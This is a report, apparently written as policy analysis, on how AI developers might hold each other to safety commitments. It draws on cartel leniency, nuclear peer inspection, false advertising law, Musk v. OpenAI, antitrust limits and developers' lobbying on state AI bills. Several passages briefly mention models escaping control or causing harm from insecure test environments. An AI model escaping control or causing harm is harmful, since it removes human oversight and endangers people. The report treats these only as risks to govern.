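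Some of the cooperation was legal. The Commission's competition department saw no reason to pursue the companies for agreeing on a standard opening for AdBlue tanks, which let drivers use any bottle or pump. It also accepted shared minimum quality requirements for parts, because each company remained free to demand more. The illegal agreement on tanks, by contrast, worked as an upper limit on quality.

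Daimler revealed the cartel to the Commission and paid no fine, because EU rules grant full immunity to the first member to supply evidence. The Local's *Daimler could dodge billions in fines* (2017) cited German reports that Daimler had gone to the authorities well before Volkswagen, which did so in July 2016. Clean Energy Wire's *Daimler beat VW to making voluntary disclosure* says that Volkswagen, as the second to come forward, could have its fine cut by at most half, and only if its evidence added something substantial. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* gives the discounts, and Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021) gives the final fines.

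| Company | Discount for confessing | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | 100%, worth about €727 million | None |
| Volkswagen group | 45% | €502,362,000 |
| BMW | None | €372,827,000 |

The Commission cut the fines by 10% because the companies settled, and by another 20% because it had never before punished a cartel purely for holding back technical development.

Immunity for the first member to confess changes a company's choice. Suppose Daimler had thought there was a 20% chance, to use an invented figure, that another member would confess first and leave it facing the full €727 million fine. Staying silent would have had an expected cost of 0.2 × €727 million, or about €145 million, and any sign that another member was more likely to confess would have raised that figure. Confessing first reduced the fine to zero. Each member also knew that the others were making the same calculation, which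 gave it a reason to hurry.

Immunity also deals with the fear of retaliation that may keep AI developers quiet about each other. Daimler was as guilty as the companies it reported, so without immunity, reporting them would have led to a fine for Daimler too.

The agreement lasted five years, which suggests that the incentive has limits. *The decline and fall of the leniency programme in Europe* (2018), a law firm's article, points out that companies have no legal duty to report a cartel they discover they are part of, and may prefer to leave it without asking for immunity. Still, the reward can work repeatedly. In a later case, the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over a cartel in the recycling of old vehicles. Recycling Magazine's *Commission fines car manufacturers over end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel* reports that Mercedes-Benz, formerly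 Daimler, again escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

### Five conditions, applied to AI developers

The three industries differed in whether companies shared the losses from each other's failures, whether anyone inspected them, whether an outsider could impose a serious penalty, whether companies gained by reporting each other, and how directly they competed.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Car making | AI developers, December 2026 |
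|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared losses | Reputation | Reputation and a jointly owned insurer | Few from weak exhaust cleaning | Reputation |
| Inspection | Self-assessment; outside certification from 2005 | Every site every two years, partly by other utilities' staff | None by competitors | A few outside evaluators, by invitation |
| Outside penalty | Little under the code itself | Shutdown | Fines of hundreds of millions of euros | Small fines in California, potentially large ones in the EU |
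| Direct competition | Moderate | Little | Strong | Strong |
| Reward for reporting | None | None | Immunity for the first to confess | None |
| Result | Members improved no faster than others | Utilities policed each other | Silence, then a confession | Occasional public accusations |

Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, particularly as nuclear power had four of the conditions at once. They suggest two ways to get companies to act on what they know about each other. The utilities needed no reward for exposing a bad plant, because they feared it would have an accident and had little to gain from its embarrassment. The carmakers competed directly, and one of them reported the others because the law made it very expensive to be the second to report.

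AI developers share losses mainly through the industry's reputation. The Hugging Face break-in made the whole industry look careless, not just OpenAI. But developers don't seem to have anything like the utilities' insurer, which gave each company a financial stake in the others' grades. If they insured each other against the damage an escaped model might do, a developer with insecure test environments would cost its competitors money, and they would want to inspect those environments before agreeing to insure that developer.

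Such inspections would be hard to staff the way INPO staffs its own. An engineer from another utility could spend two weeks inside a nuclear plant and learn little that would hurt its owner, but an OpenAI researcher might learn in the same time how Anthropic trains its next model. The National Commission heard a similar warning about offshore drilling from an official who thought companies might refuse to let competitors see confidential technology. Anthropic's redactions of METR's October assessment reflect the same concern.

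Independent inspectors avoid part of this problem, and paying for them need not be an obstacle. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, just under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. It spent some of that on matching the industry's salaries, so that its inspectors knew as much as the people they inspected. But AI developers have no private meeting where chief executives hear how their competitors were graded. Auditors under the White House accord report to each company's own board, and the Frontier Model Forum doesn't grade its members. Developers could share only their grades without revealing how they train their models, although a competitor that learned of a bad grade would be tempted to leak it to customers, a temptation that utilities didn't have.

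The penalties are also weaker than the threat of a shutdown. SB 53's fines are small, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI also seeks an injunction, a court order that could restrict what the company does. An injunction would be closer to the power used at Peach Bottom. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, which is comparable to what the carmakers faced.

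No AI law offers a competitor immunity like Daimler's. Immunity would also be poorly suited to most of the breaches that developers have accused each other of, because a company that releases a model without a system card has no accomplice to report it. It would be more useful where several developers shared a failing, such as an agreement to keep their safety tests easy. There is no public evidence of such an agreement, and competitors could have stayed silent about Google's late model card in 2025 without one. Regulators could also offer lighter penalties to the first developer to disclose a fault that others probably share, as OpenAI and then Anthropic did with their test environments. In California that offer would be worth at most $1 million per violation, compared with the €727 million that Daimler saved.

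## Legal routes for one developer to act against another

AI developers sue each other, though rarely over safety. In June 2026 a federal judge permanently dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer (Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's companies also brought an antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI. In September 2026 they resolved their claims against Apple but continued those against OpenAI (Katz, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026).

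A developer that wants a court to act on a competitor's safety failings has to show that it lost business because of them or that they broke a promise made to it. It can complain to an authority without showing either, but the authority then decides what to do.

### False advertising suits

The Lanham Act, the main American trademark law, also allows businesses to sue over false advertising. The law firm Troutman's guide, *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), lists what the business must prove. The other company must have made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising that crossed state lines. The statement must have deceived, or tended to deceive, a substantial part of its audience on a point that mattered to buyers. It must also have injured the suing business or be likely to.

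If the statement is literally false, the court presumes that it deceived people. If it is only misleading, the plaintiff usually needs a consumer survey to show deception. A successful plaintiff can recover its own losses, the other company's profits from the false claim and the cost of corrective advertising. The court can also order the company to stop making the claim, sometimes before the trial.

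In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court settled who may sue for false advertising. Static Control made chips for companies that refilled Lexmark's printer cartridges, and it complained that Lexmark had told those companies the chips were illegal. The court let the suit go ahead even though Static Control only supplied Lexmark's competitors and did not compete with Lexmark directly. It replaced several older tests with one rule, quoted in full in *We all stand* (Tushnet, 2014). The plaintiff must show an injury to its sales or business reputation, and the false statement must be a sufficiently direct, or "proximate", cause of that injury. Consumers and watchdogs can't sue under this rule because they have no sales to lose.

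Proximate cause is a serious obstacle for a software company. Scholtes (2015) warned that plaintiffs might have to provide too much detail at the start of a case, particularly where the advertiser has a small market share or the harm spreads through network effects, as it often does in software. A business may have chosen Grok over Claude for its price, speed or benchmark results, and Anthropic would have to show that a false statement about safety was a substantial reason for that choice.

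A regulator's involvement does not necessarily block a competitor's suit. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the pomegranate juice maker POM sued Coca-Cola over a drink labelled "pomegranate blueberry" that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice. Coca-Cola argued that federal food labelling law, which private companies can't enforce, left no room for the suit. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because competitors often notice unfair practices sooner and understand them better than officials do. POM still lost in 2016, when a jury found that the label had not misled buyers. Similarly, only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, which forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but a competitor that lost sales through such a statement could probably still bring a federal case.

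Much of what developers say about safety is too vague to sue over. Courts tolerate "puffery", or boasting that no reasonable buyer would rely on. *Best Explanation and Update on Puffery You Will Ever Read* (2017) explains that this protection weakens as a claim becomes more measurable. "Our safest model yet" is probably puffery, while "refuses 99% of harmful requests" is a factual claim.

Two recent cases show how much depends on a claim's wording. In the first, two bourbon companies each claimed to be the first with African American owners, one because it had opened its own distillery and the other because it had distilled earlier at somebody else's. Tushnet (2026) reports in *CA6 interprets literal falsity narrowly but says materiality implements the standing requirement* that the challenger lost in March 2026 because it had neither an unambiguously false statement nor evidence of deception.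 A developer's claim that "we tested the model thoroughly" is ambiguous in the same way. In the second case, a maker of waste disposal units won an early order against a competitor that advertised its units' horsepower by the electricity they drew rather than the motor's output. Tushnet notes in *literal falsity can exist without bald-faced lies, 9th Circuit confirms* that the appeals court upheld the order in December 2025. A developer could face the same argument if it says its model "passed" a test that the model passed only by an unusual definition.

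It is also unclear which documents count as advertising. Sales pages do, and so do social media posts by paid promoters. Tushnet (2026) describes the point about promoters as undisputed in a case between the online retailers Shein and Temu. A system card is harder to classify, because developers write it for researchers and regulators as well as customers. The posts in which Barak and Marks criticised xAI probably weren't advertising, since neither man was selling anything. If OpenAI had made the same accusations in an advertisement, xAI could have sued over any that were false, such as the suggestion that it had run no tests.

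### The advertising industry's tribunal

American companies can also complain about a competitor's advertising to the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the advertising industry set up in 1971 amid calls for government regulation. NAD is part of a non-profit, BBB National Programs, and has no official powers. The advertiser has to show that it had support for its claim, so the challenger need not prove the claim false. NAD then recommends that the advertiser keep the claim, change it or drop it. It awards no money, and its rules forbid the winner from using the decision in promotion.

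BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the results for the 143 cases that NAD closed that year. Competitors brought 106 of them, NAD opened 34 on its own initiative, and public interest groups brought three.

| How the 106 competitor cases ended | Number |
|---|---|
| NAD found the claims supported | 5 |
| NAD found some claims supported; the advertiser was to change or drop others | 19 |
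| The advertiser was to change or drop the claims | 41 |
| NAD closed the case without a decision | 12 |
| NAD referred the case to the government | 6 |
| Follow-up of an earlier decision, closed by NAD | 19 |
| Follow-up of an earlier decision, referred to the government | 4 |

Challengers got at least part of what they wanted in 60 of the 65 cases (92%) that ended with a finding on the claims. Companies presumably bring the cases they expect to win, so this rate overstates how often advertisements in general are misleading. An appeal board upheld NAD in all eight appeals it heard.

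Advertisers don't have to comply, but most do. According to BBB National Programs, when an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow a decision, NAD refers the matter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which reviews it for possible action. NAD referred 12 of the 143 cases (8%) to the government.

AI developers have appeared before NAD as advertisers, but apparently they have not challenged each other there. The 2025 report lists only one case under computers and software, which NAD itself opened against Microsoft. Microsoft's study of its Copilot assistant showed that users felt more productive, but did not show that they actually were. NAD also opened a case about iPhone features that Apple advertised.

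Some NAD cases concern safety claims. According to the law firm Katten, NAD examined a baby monitor that recognised crying with about 78% accuracy, and only at certain distances, and decided that the advertising could give parents assurances the maker had not substantiated. Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* describes a case NAD closed in August 2026 about a fall-detection system for care homes, which the maker had advertised as over 99% accurate. NAD also started that inquiry itself, as it often does when consumers can't easily check a claim about health or safety. Most claims about dangerous capabilities would also be safety claims that consumers can't easily check.

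### A developer advertises a test it never ran

Suppose developer A claims on its sales page that outside biologists tested whether its new model would help users with dangerous pathogens before releasing it, and that the model passed. In fact, nobody ran the test. Developer B sells a similar model and has just lost a contract with a group of hospitals that asked both companies about such testing.

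B has a good case in theory. The statement is specific and literally false, it appears in advertising, and the hospitals' question shows that buyers cared. Suppose the claim won A 40 contracts with a profit of $100,000 each, and B can show that it would otherwise have won ten of them. B's loss is $1 million, but the court could instead order A to hand over its profits from the claim, which might be as much as $4 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 for a false statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million.

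B would have difficulty finding out whether a biologist had examined A's model, because B can't see A's test records and the model behaves the same either way. B might hear from specialists in the small field of biosecurity that none of them examined it, or learn this from an employee who has moved from A to B, though revealing confidential information could lead to a trade secrets suit. B needs enough evidence of this kind to get past A's first request to dismiss the case. After that, American litigation rules let B demand A's documents and question A's staff under oath, which no voluntary commitment allows a competitor to do.

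B would start in a better position at NAD, because A would have to produce the test. NAD aims to decide simple questions within 20 business days on its fast track. B would get no money and couldn't use the result to promote itself, so it would have less reason to bring the case for marketing.

Neither procedure would necessarily make A run the test. A could comply by deleting the sentence from its website, which would not make its model any safer. B would have had no grounds for complaint if A had never mentioned testing. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, so competitors had no card to check for false statements, while a developer that publishes 200 pages on its tests gives them many statements to check. False advertising law therefore works best alongside a law such as SB 53 that requires developers to make disclosures.

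### Complaints to authorities

A competitor can also report a developer to the government, which has investigative powers that the competitor lacks. The main American and European AI laws give competitors little or no special standing when they do.

| Authority | Who may bring a matter to it | Who may seek a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General, under SB 53 | Anyone may write, with no right to a decision | Only the Attorney General |
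| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers must report critical safety incidents; members of the public may | Not this office, which collects the reports |
| The EU's AI Office, on general-purpose models | Businesses that build on the model have a formal right to complain; a panel of independent scientists can send alerts | The European Commission |
| National authorities in the EU, on finished AI products | Any person or company | Those authorities |
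| The Federal Trade Commission | Anyone may write, with no right to a decision | The Commission |

SB 53 gives Anthropic no more right to an answer about OpenAI than the Midas Project had when it made its allegations. Anthropic could use the public channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but that channel covers events such as a model escaping control and injuring someone, not a missing report.

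California's general unfair competition law might offer a way around this. It lets a private party that has lost money or property sue over a business practice that breaks another law. That law could in principle be SB 53, though no court seems to have decided the question. At best, the competitor could win an order to stop the practice and the return of money it had lost to the developer, but not damages. In a note on a May 2026 ruling about Eight Sleep and Orion Longevity, Tushnet observes that competitors need to show less injury under the Lanham Act than under California's statutes.

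The EU comes closest to giving competitors their own right to act. The AI Act allows a "downstream provider", a company that builds another developer's model into its own AI system, to complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules. The complaint must give reasons and set out the facts and the provisions concerned, but it can't force the AI Office to open a case. Microsoft trains models and also builds products on OpenAI's, so it would presumably qualify. Merely selling a competing model, as Anthropic does, would not be enough. The right is evidently meant for customers, who need information about a model to meet their own legal duties.

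The companies to which this right would be most useful also have reasons not to use it, since a downstream provider depends on its supplier for access to the model. Suppliers can withdraw that access, as Anthropic did when it cut OpenAI off from Claude in 2025. There is no public record of a frontier developer filing a complaint about another's safety practices through any of the channels in the table, though one could have been filed confidentially.

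### The federal inquiry and California's lawsuit

In 2026 public authorities began treating developers' statements about safety as claims to consumers. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Brinsa, *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, 2026). In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

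The FTC can act against a company whose statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. It expects companies to have evidence for an objective claim before they make it, so it doesn't have to prove the claim is false. Brinsa, a consultant, suggests that words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored" could become testable claims if a salesperson uses them to tell a business how its AI agents run.

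The agency has already applied this reasoning to a small AI company. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* quotes the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, who called this "no better than a coin toss" and said that such claims make it harder for legitimate companies to reach customers. The proposed order barred Workado from making similar unsupported claims. An accuracy rate is much easier to check than a company's claim to have a model under control.

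Competitors seem to have played no direct part in the federal investigation. Officials say it started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that July. But OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, so one developer indirectly produced evidence that the FTC can now use against another. The agency also planned to ask METR for information. That could make developers more reluctant to let outside evaluators see their worst incidents, unless the law or the White House accord requires them to.

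California's November lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, but nothing the state has published suggests that a competing developer asked for the suit.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The most ambitious attempt by the owner of one AI developer to hold another to its founding purpose was against OpenAI. It ended in May 2026 without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

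Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and contributed $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, first in state court and then in federal court. He said they had taken his money on the promise of a charity that would develop AI for humanity, then turned the charity into a business. He later asked the court to stop OpenAI from "abandoning its mission as a safety-first charitable organization", a phrase OpenAI (2026) quoted in a pretrial filing.

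Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the case a year before the trial, in Gonzalez Rogers (2025), *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*. She found no express contract, because the two sides had never written one and Musk was relying on emails. She allowed him to argue that the two sides' conduct implied a contract and that OpenAI had committed fraud. She had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI made legally binding promises. She did not let him sue on behalf of OpenAI's non-profit.

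The complaint also included a Lanham Act claim, which seems to be the only one that a frontier developer has brought over another developer's statements about its own purpose. Musk and xAI argued that OpenAI's false statements had injured them as its direct competitors. The judge dismissed Musk's part of the claim because he "is not xAI himself", but did not dismiss xAI's. Musk's separate claim under California's advertising law failed because he had helped to write the statements that he said had misled him (Tushnet, 2025, *court holds Elon Musk couldn’t be deceived by statements he coauthored*).

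By the trial in spring 2026, Musk's main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The judge told Musk's lawyer that existential risk from AI was outside the trial's scope. Musk wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's non-profit foundation, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and dismantle the for-profit company (Ruwitch, 2026).

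OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's position as a competitor in their defence. Their lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury it was too late to "gin up something to harm a competitor", TIME (2026) reported. Musk had asked in April for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity rather than to him. This made him look less greedy but didn't remove the conflict, because xAI would benefit from harm to OpenAI whoever received the money. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* argues that if Musk can't control OpenAI, he is better off with it as a pure non-profit operating below scale. He could have wanted that outcome and still been sincere about the charity.

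On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). Musk announced an appeal, but there seems to have been no ruling on it by December. A second phase on his antitrust claims also remained possible, though Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI would make those claims harder to prove.

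OpenAI also countersued Musk, accusing him of a "years-long harassment campaign" that included a sham bid for its assets. The judge refused to dismiss that claim in August 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). California generally protects what people say in the course of a lawsuit, but the judge found that Musk's statements to the media about the bid were too far removed from the court proceedings to be protected, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025).

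Other developers could not easily copy this lawsuit. Musk got to trial because he had been a donor, whereas Google and Anthropic never gave OpenAI money in return for a promise. Meta, another competitor, instead wrote to California's Attorney General in December 2024, asking him to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The Attorney General declined to join Musk's suit, but he and his counterpart in Delaware negotiated with OpenAI. In October 2025 they let a revised restructuring go ahead on the conditions that the non-profit stay in control and that a safety committee keep its power to halt a release. Musk's suit and Meta's letter may have added to the pressure, as did a long campaign by charities and former employees. Musk won no safety concessions from the court after more than two years of litigation.

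### What competitors may not do together

Developers might prefer to punish a careless competitor themselves. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computing power that other developers need, and they could agree to refuse it to any company that releases a frontier model without a system card. Such an agreement would be a much stronger sanction than a critical post on X, but it would probably be illegal in the United States.

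The leading case is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). The Guild, a group of dress designers and manufacturers, tried to stop other firms from copying its members' designs in the 1930s. Its members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and the Guild employed inspectors, held hearings and fined members who broke its rules. It argued that copying was wrong and that it was protecting the trade. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence, even if the copying was unlawful, because the Guild had acted as a private government with its own courts. A group of AI developers that judged and punished breaches of the Seoul commitments would look rather similar.

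A safety motive doesn't make an agreement to limit competition legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. American antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for buyers, including for the safety of what they buy, and the court said that only Congress could make an exception. An agreement between AI developers to release models more slowly for safety reasons would face the same objection.

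These rulings still allow much cooperation. A developer may decide on its own to stop dealing with a careless competitor, and any number of its employees may criticise one. Since the 1980s, courts have mostly reserved automatic condemnation for boycotts by companies that have market power or control something their target needs, and they weigh the benefits and harms of other joint rules. Competitors can also agree on technical standards if buyers remain free to ignore them. The European Commission accepted shared minimum quality requirements even among the carmakers it fined over diesel exhaust. But a developer's lawyers can't be sure in advance whether a safety agreement is legal, and a company that loses an American antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused.

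Several people have proposed ways to reduce the antitrust risk. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett suggested that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should pause related work too. They recognised that agreeing to do this might break antitrust law, and considered versions in which developers share an auditor or the law requires the pause. Congress could also extend existing protections. Since 1984, companies that notify the government of a joint research project have faced only single rather than triple damages, and a 2015 cybersecurity law protected companies that shared information about threats. As of December 2026, Congress does not seem to have passed an exemption for agreements on AI safety. The Department of Justice can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. But in December 2024 the Department and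 the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which made the risk harder to judge.

Companies are much freer to ask the government to act against a competitor. In the 1950s a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign to turn lawmakers and the public against long-distance trucking, partly through organisations that appeared independent. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to lobby together for a law, even if they want it only to ruin another business. The Court applied the same rule to efforts to influence public officials in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), and later extended it to lawsuits. Lawyers call this rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

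The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects petitions to government from antitrust liability, has an exception for shams, such as a baseless lawsuit filed to burden a competitor with the proceedings. An honest complaint to California's Attorney General about a missing safety report would be safe, whether developers filed it alone or jointly. Three developers could also lawfully campaign for a statute that closed a competitor down, but they could face ruinous damages if they agreed among themselves to cut it off from computing power.

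## Which developers have backed binding rules

AI developers have lobbied on both sides of most major laws on frontier models since 2024. Anthropic has supported such laws more often than its competitors, though usually with reservations. Google and Meta have mostly opposed them or said little. OpenAI opposed them at first and now recommends some over others.

### Why a developer may want its own practices made law

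A developer that already tests its models and publishes the results pays for work that its competitors can skip. Suppose the work costs $5 million per model (an invented figure) and each developer releases five models a year. A competitor that skips the work saves $25 million a year, which it can spend on computing power or lower prices. A law requiring everyone to do the work would remove that saving without raising the first developer's costs.

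Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. In its statement, Anthropic (2025) noted that it already published a safety framework and system cards, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft did much the same. It warned that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. It said the bill would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". The following month, David Sacks, a presidential adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or lobbying to shape the rules in its own favour.

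The argument works only if breaking the law costs more than obeying it. In the example, a competitor that skipped all five reports and paid SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for each would still be $20 million ahead, at least until the state went back to court or customers objected.

Anthropic also approved of the bill's exemption for startups and smaller companies, and it asked for some stronger rules. It worried that the threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. It preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

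### California's two attempts

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required more than SB 53 did a year later. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

Anthropic at first offered only conditional support. In a letter that July, it asked legislators to remove the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred, among other changes. Legislators made many of these changes, and on 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this.

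凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a long post from December 2026 in which Amodei described his part in the bill. He had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, because all of them hated the bill far more than most legislation. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor to repeat the company's position.

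The other large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly, because a developer might be liable for what others did with them.

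Musk was the exception, writing on X on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, which would also have covered xAI's larger models. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including companies that opposed the bill, also urged Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

SB 53 met less resistance in 2025 than the earlier bill had, partly because it required less. It focused on disclosure and did not require audits, and legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. Anthropic, which had cautiously recommended the earlier bill, praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued that bill.

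OpenAI neither endorsed SB 53 nor formally opposed it. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. When Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards consistency with federal policy. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web, which described SB 53 in its headline as a law that OpenAI "once fought". Meta called the bill a positive step.

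Most of the open opposition came from trade associations. Chamber of Progress, whose corporate backers include Google, opposed the bill outright, and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. A company can stay silent, or even sound friendly, while an association it helps fund argues against a bill, so developers' public statements are an incomplete guide to what they wanted.

### New York and the European code

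Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position, but he complained that the bill was too broad and that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. After Governor Hochul signed the amended version in December, both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it and called for a federal law. By then, a political group whose donors included OpenAI's president had announced a campaign to keep Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, out of Congress.

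In Europe, developers had to respond to a law that already existed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the full code of practice in the summer of 2025, though Google warned that the EU's rules might slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation.

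Signing the code is weaker evidence of support for regulation than endorsing a bill, because the AI Act binds a developer whether or not it signs.

### Illinois and Massachusetts

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly took opposite sides on an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for a catastrophe, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic opposed it, objecting to giving companies immunity in return for transparency.

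Illinois adopted a frontier AI law, SB 315, in May that requires an annual outside audit. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in its passage, and he considers it the strongest such state law in the country. He also says that after SB 53 passed, the company worked for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

The Massachusetts proposal goes furthest. It would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months, three times as often as the audits in Illinois. Unlike the Illinois law, it would also require a review of the models themselves, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). An evaluator who tests a model is more likely to find a dangerous ability than an auditor who only checks the company's procedures.

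Anthropic and safety groups support the Massachusetts proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* (PYMNTS). On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the bill and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, recommending that Massachusetts copy Illinois instead. OpenAI also warned of confusion, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

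The proposal could easily fail for reasons unrelated to AI. It is part of a bill that mainly authorises borrowing for economic development, with $575.4 million in the version the state Senate passed on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had passed its own version 148 to 2 without any rules on frontier AI. Six negotiators, including Finegold, have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). They had not finished by early December. If both chambers don't pass a final text by 5 January 2027, the bill dies.

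### The positions side by side

In the table, "none known" means the company has no known public position of its own. It may still have lobbied privately or through a trade association.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Musk or xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | **Changed:** support if amended, then probably worth passing | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk in favour |
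| California's SB 53 (2025) | In favour | **Changed:** wanted compliance elsewhere to count, later wanted a tougher law | None known | Called it a positive step | None known |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | **Changed:** criticised the first version, welcomed the amended act | Welcomed the amended act | None known | None known | None known |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Refused | Signed one chapter |
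| Illinois's SB 3444, on liability (2026) | Opposed | In favour | None known | None known | None known |
| Illinois's SB 315, on audits (2026) | In favour | Recommended it to Massachusetts | None known | None known | None known |
| Massachusetts proposal (2026) | In favour | Opposed | Opposed | None known | None known |

OpenAI has twice responded to a proposed state law by recommending rules it already had to follow. It asked California to accept the European code, which it had just signed, and it asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois's law. Complying with one set of rules is cheaper than complying with several, and copying an existing law also keeps the next state from adding requirements.

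Anthropic has been more willing to support disclosure and outside evaluation than penalties. In 2024 it wanted California to punish developers only after harm had occurred, and in 2025 Clark criticized the RAISE Act's fines. Anthropic was also cautious about penalties in 2026, when it outlined how a federal law might work.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft federal law that would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

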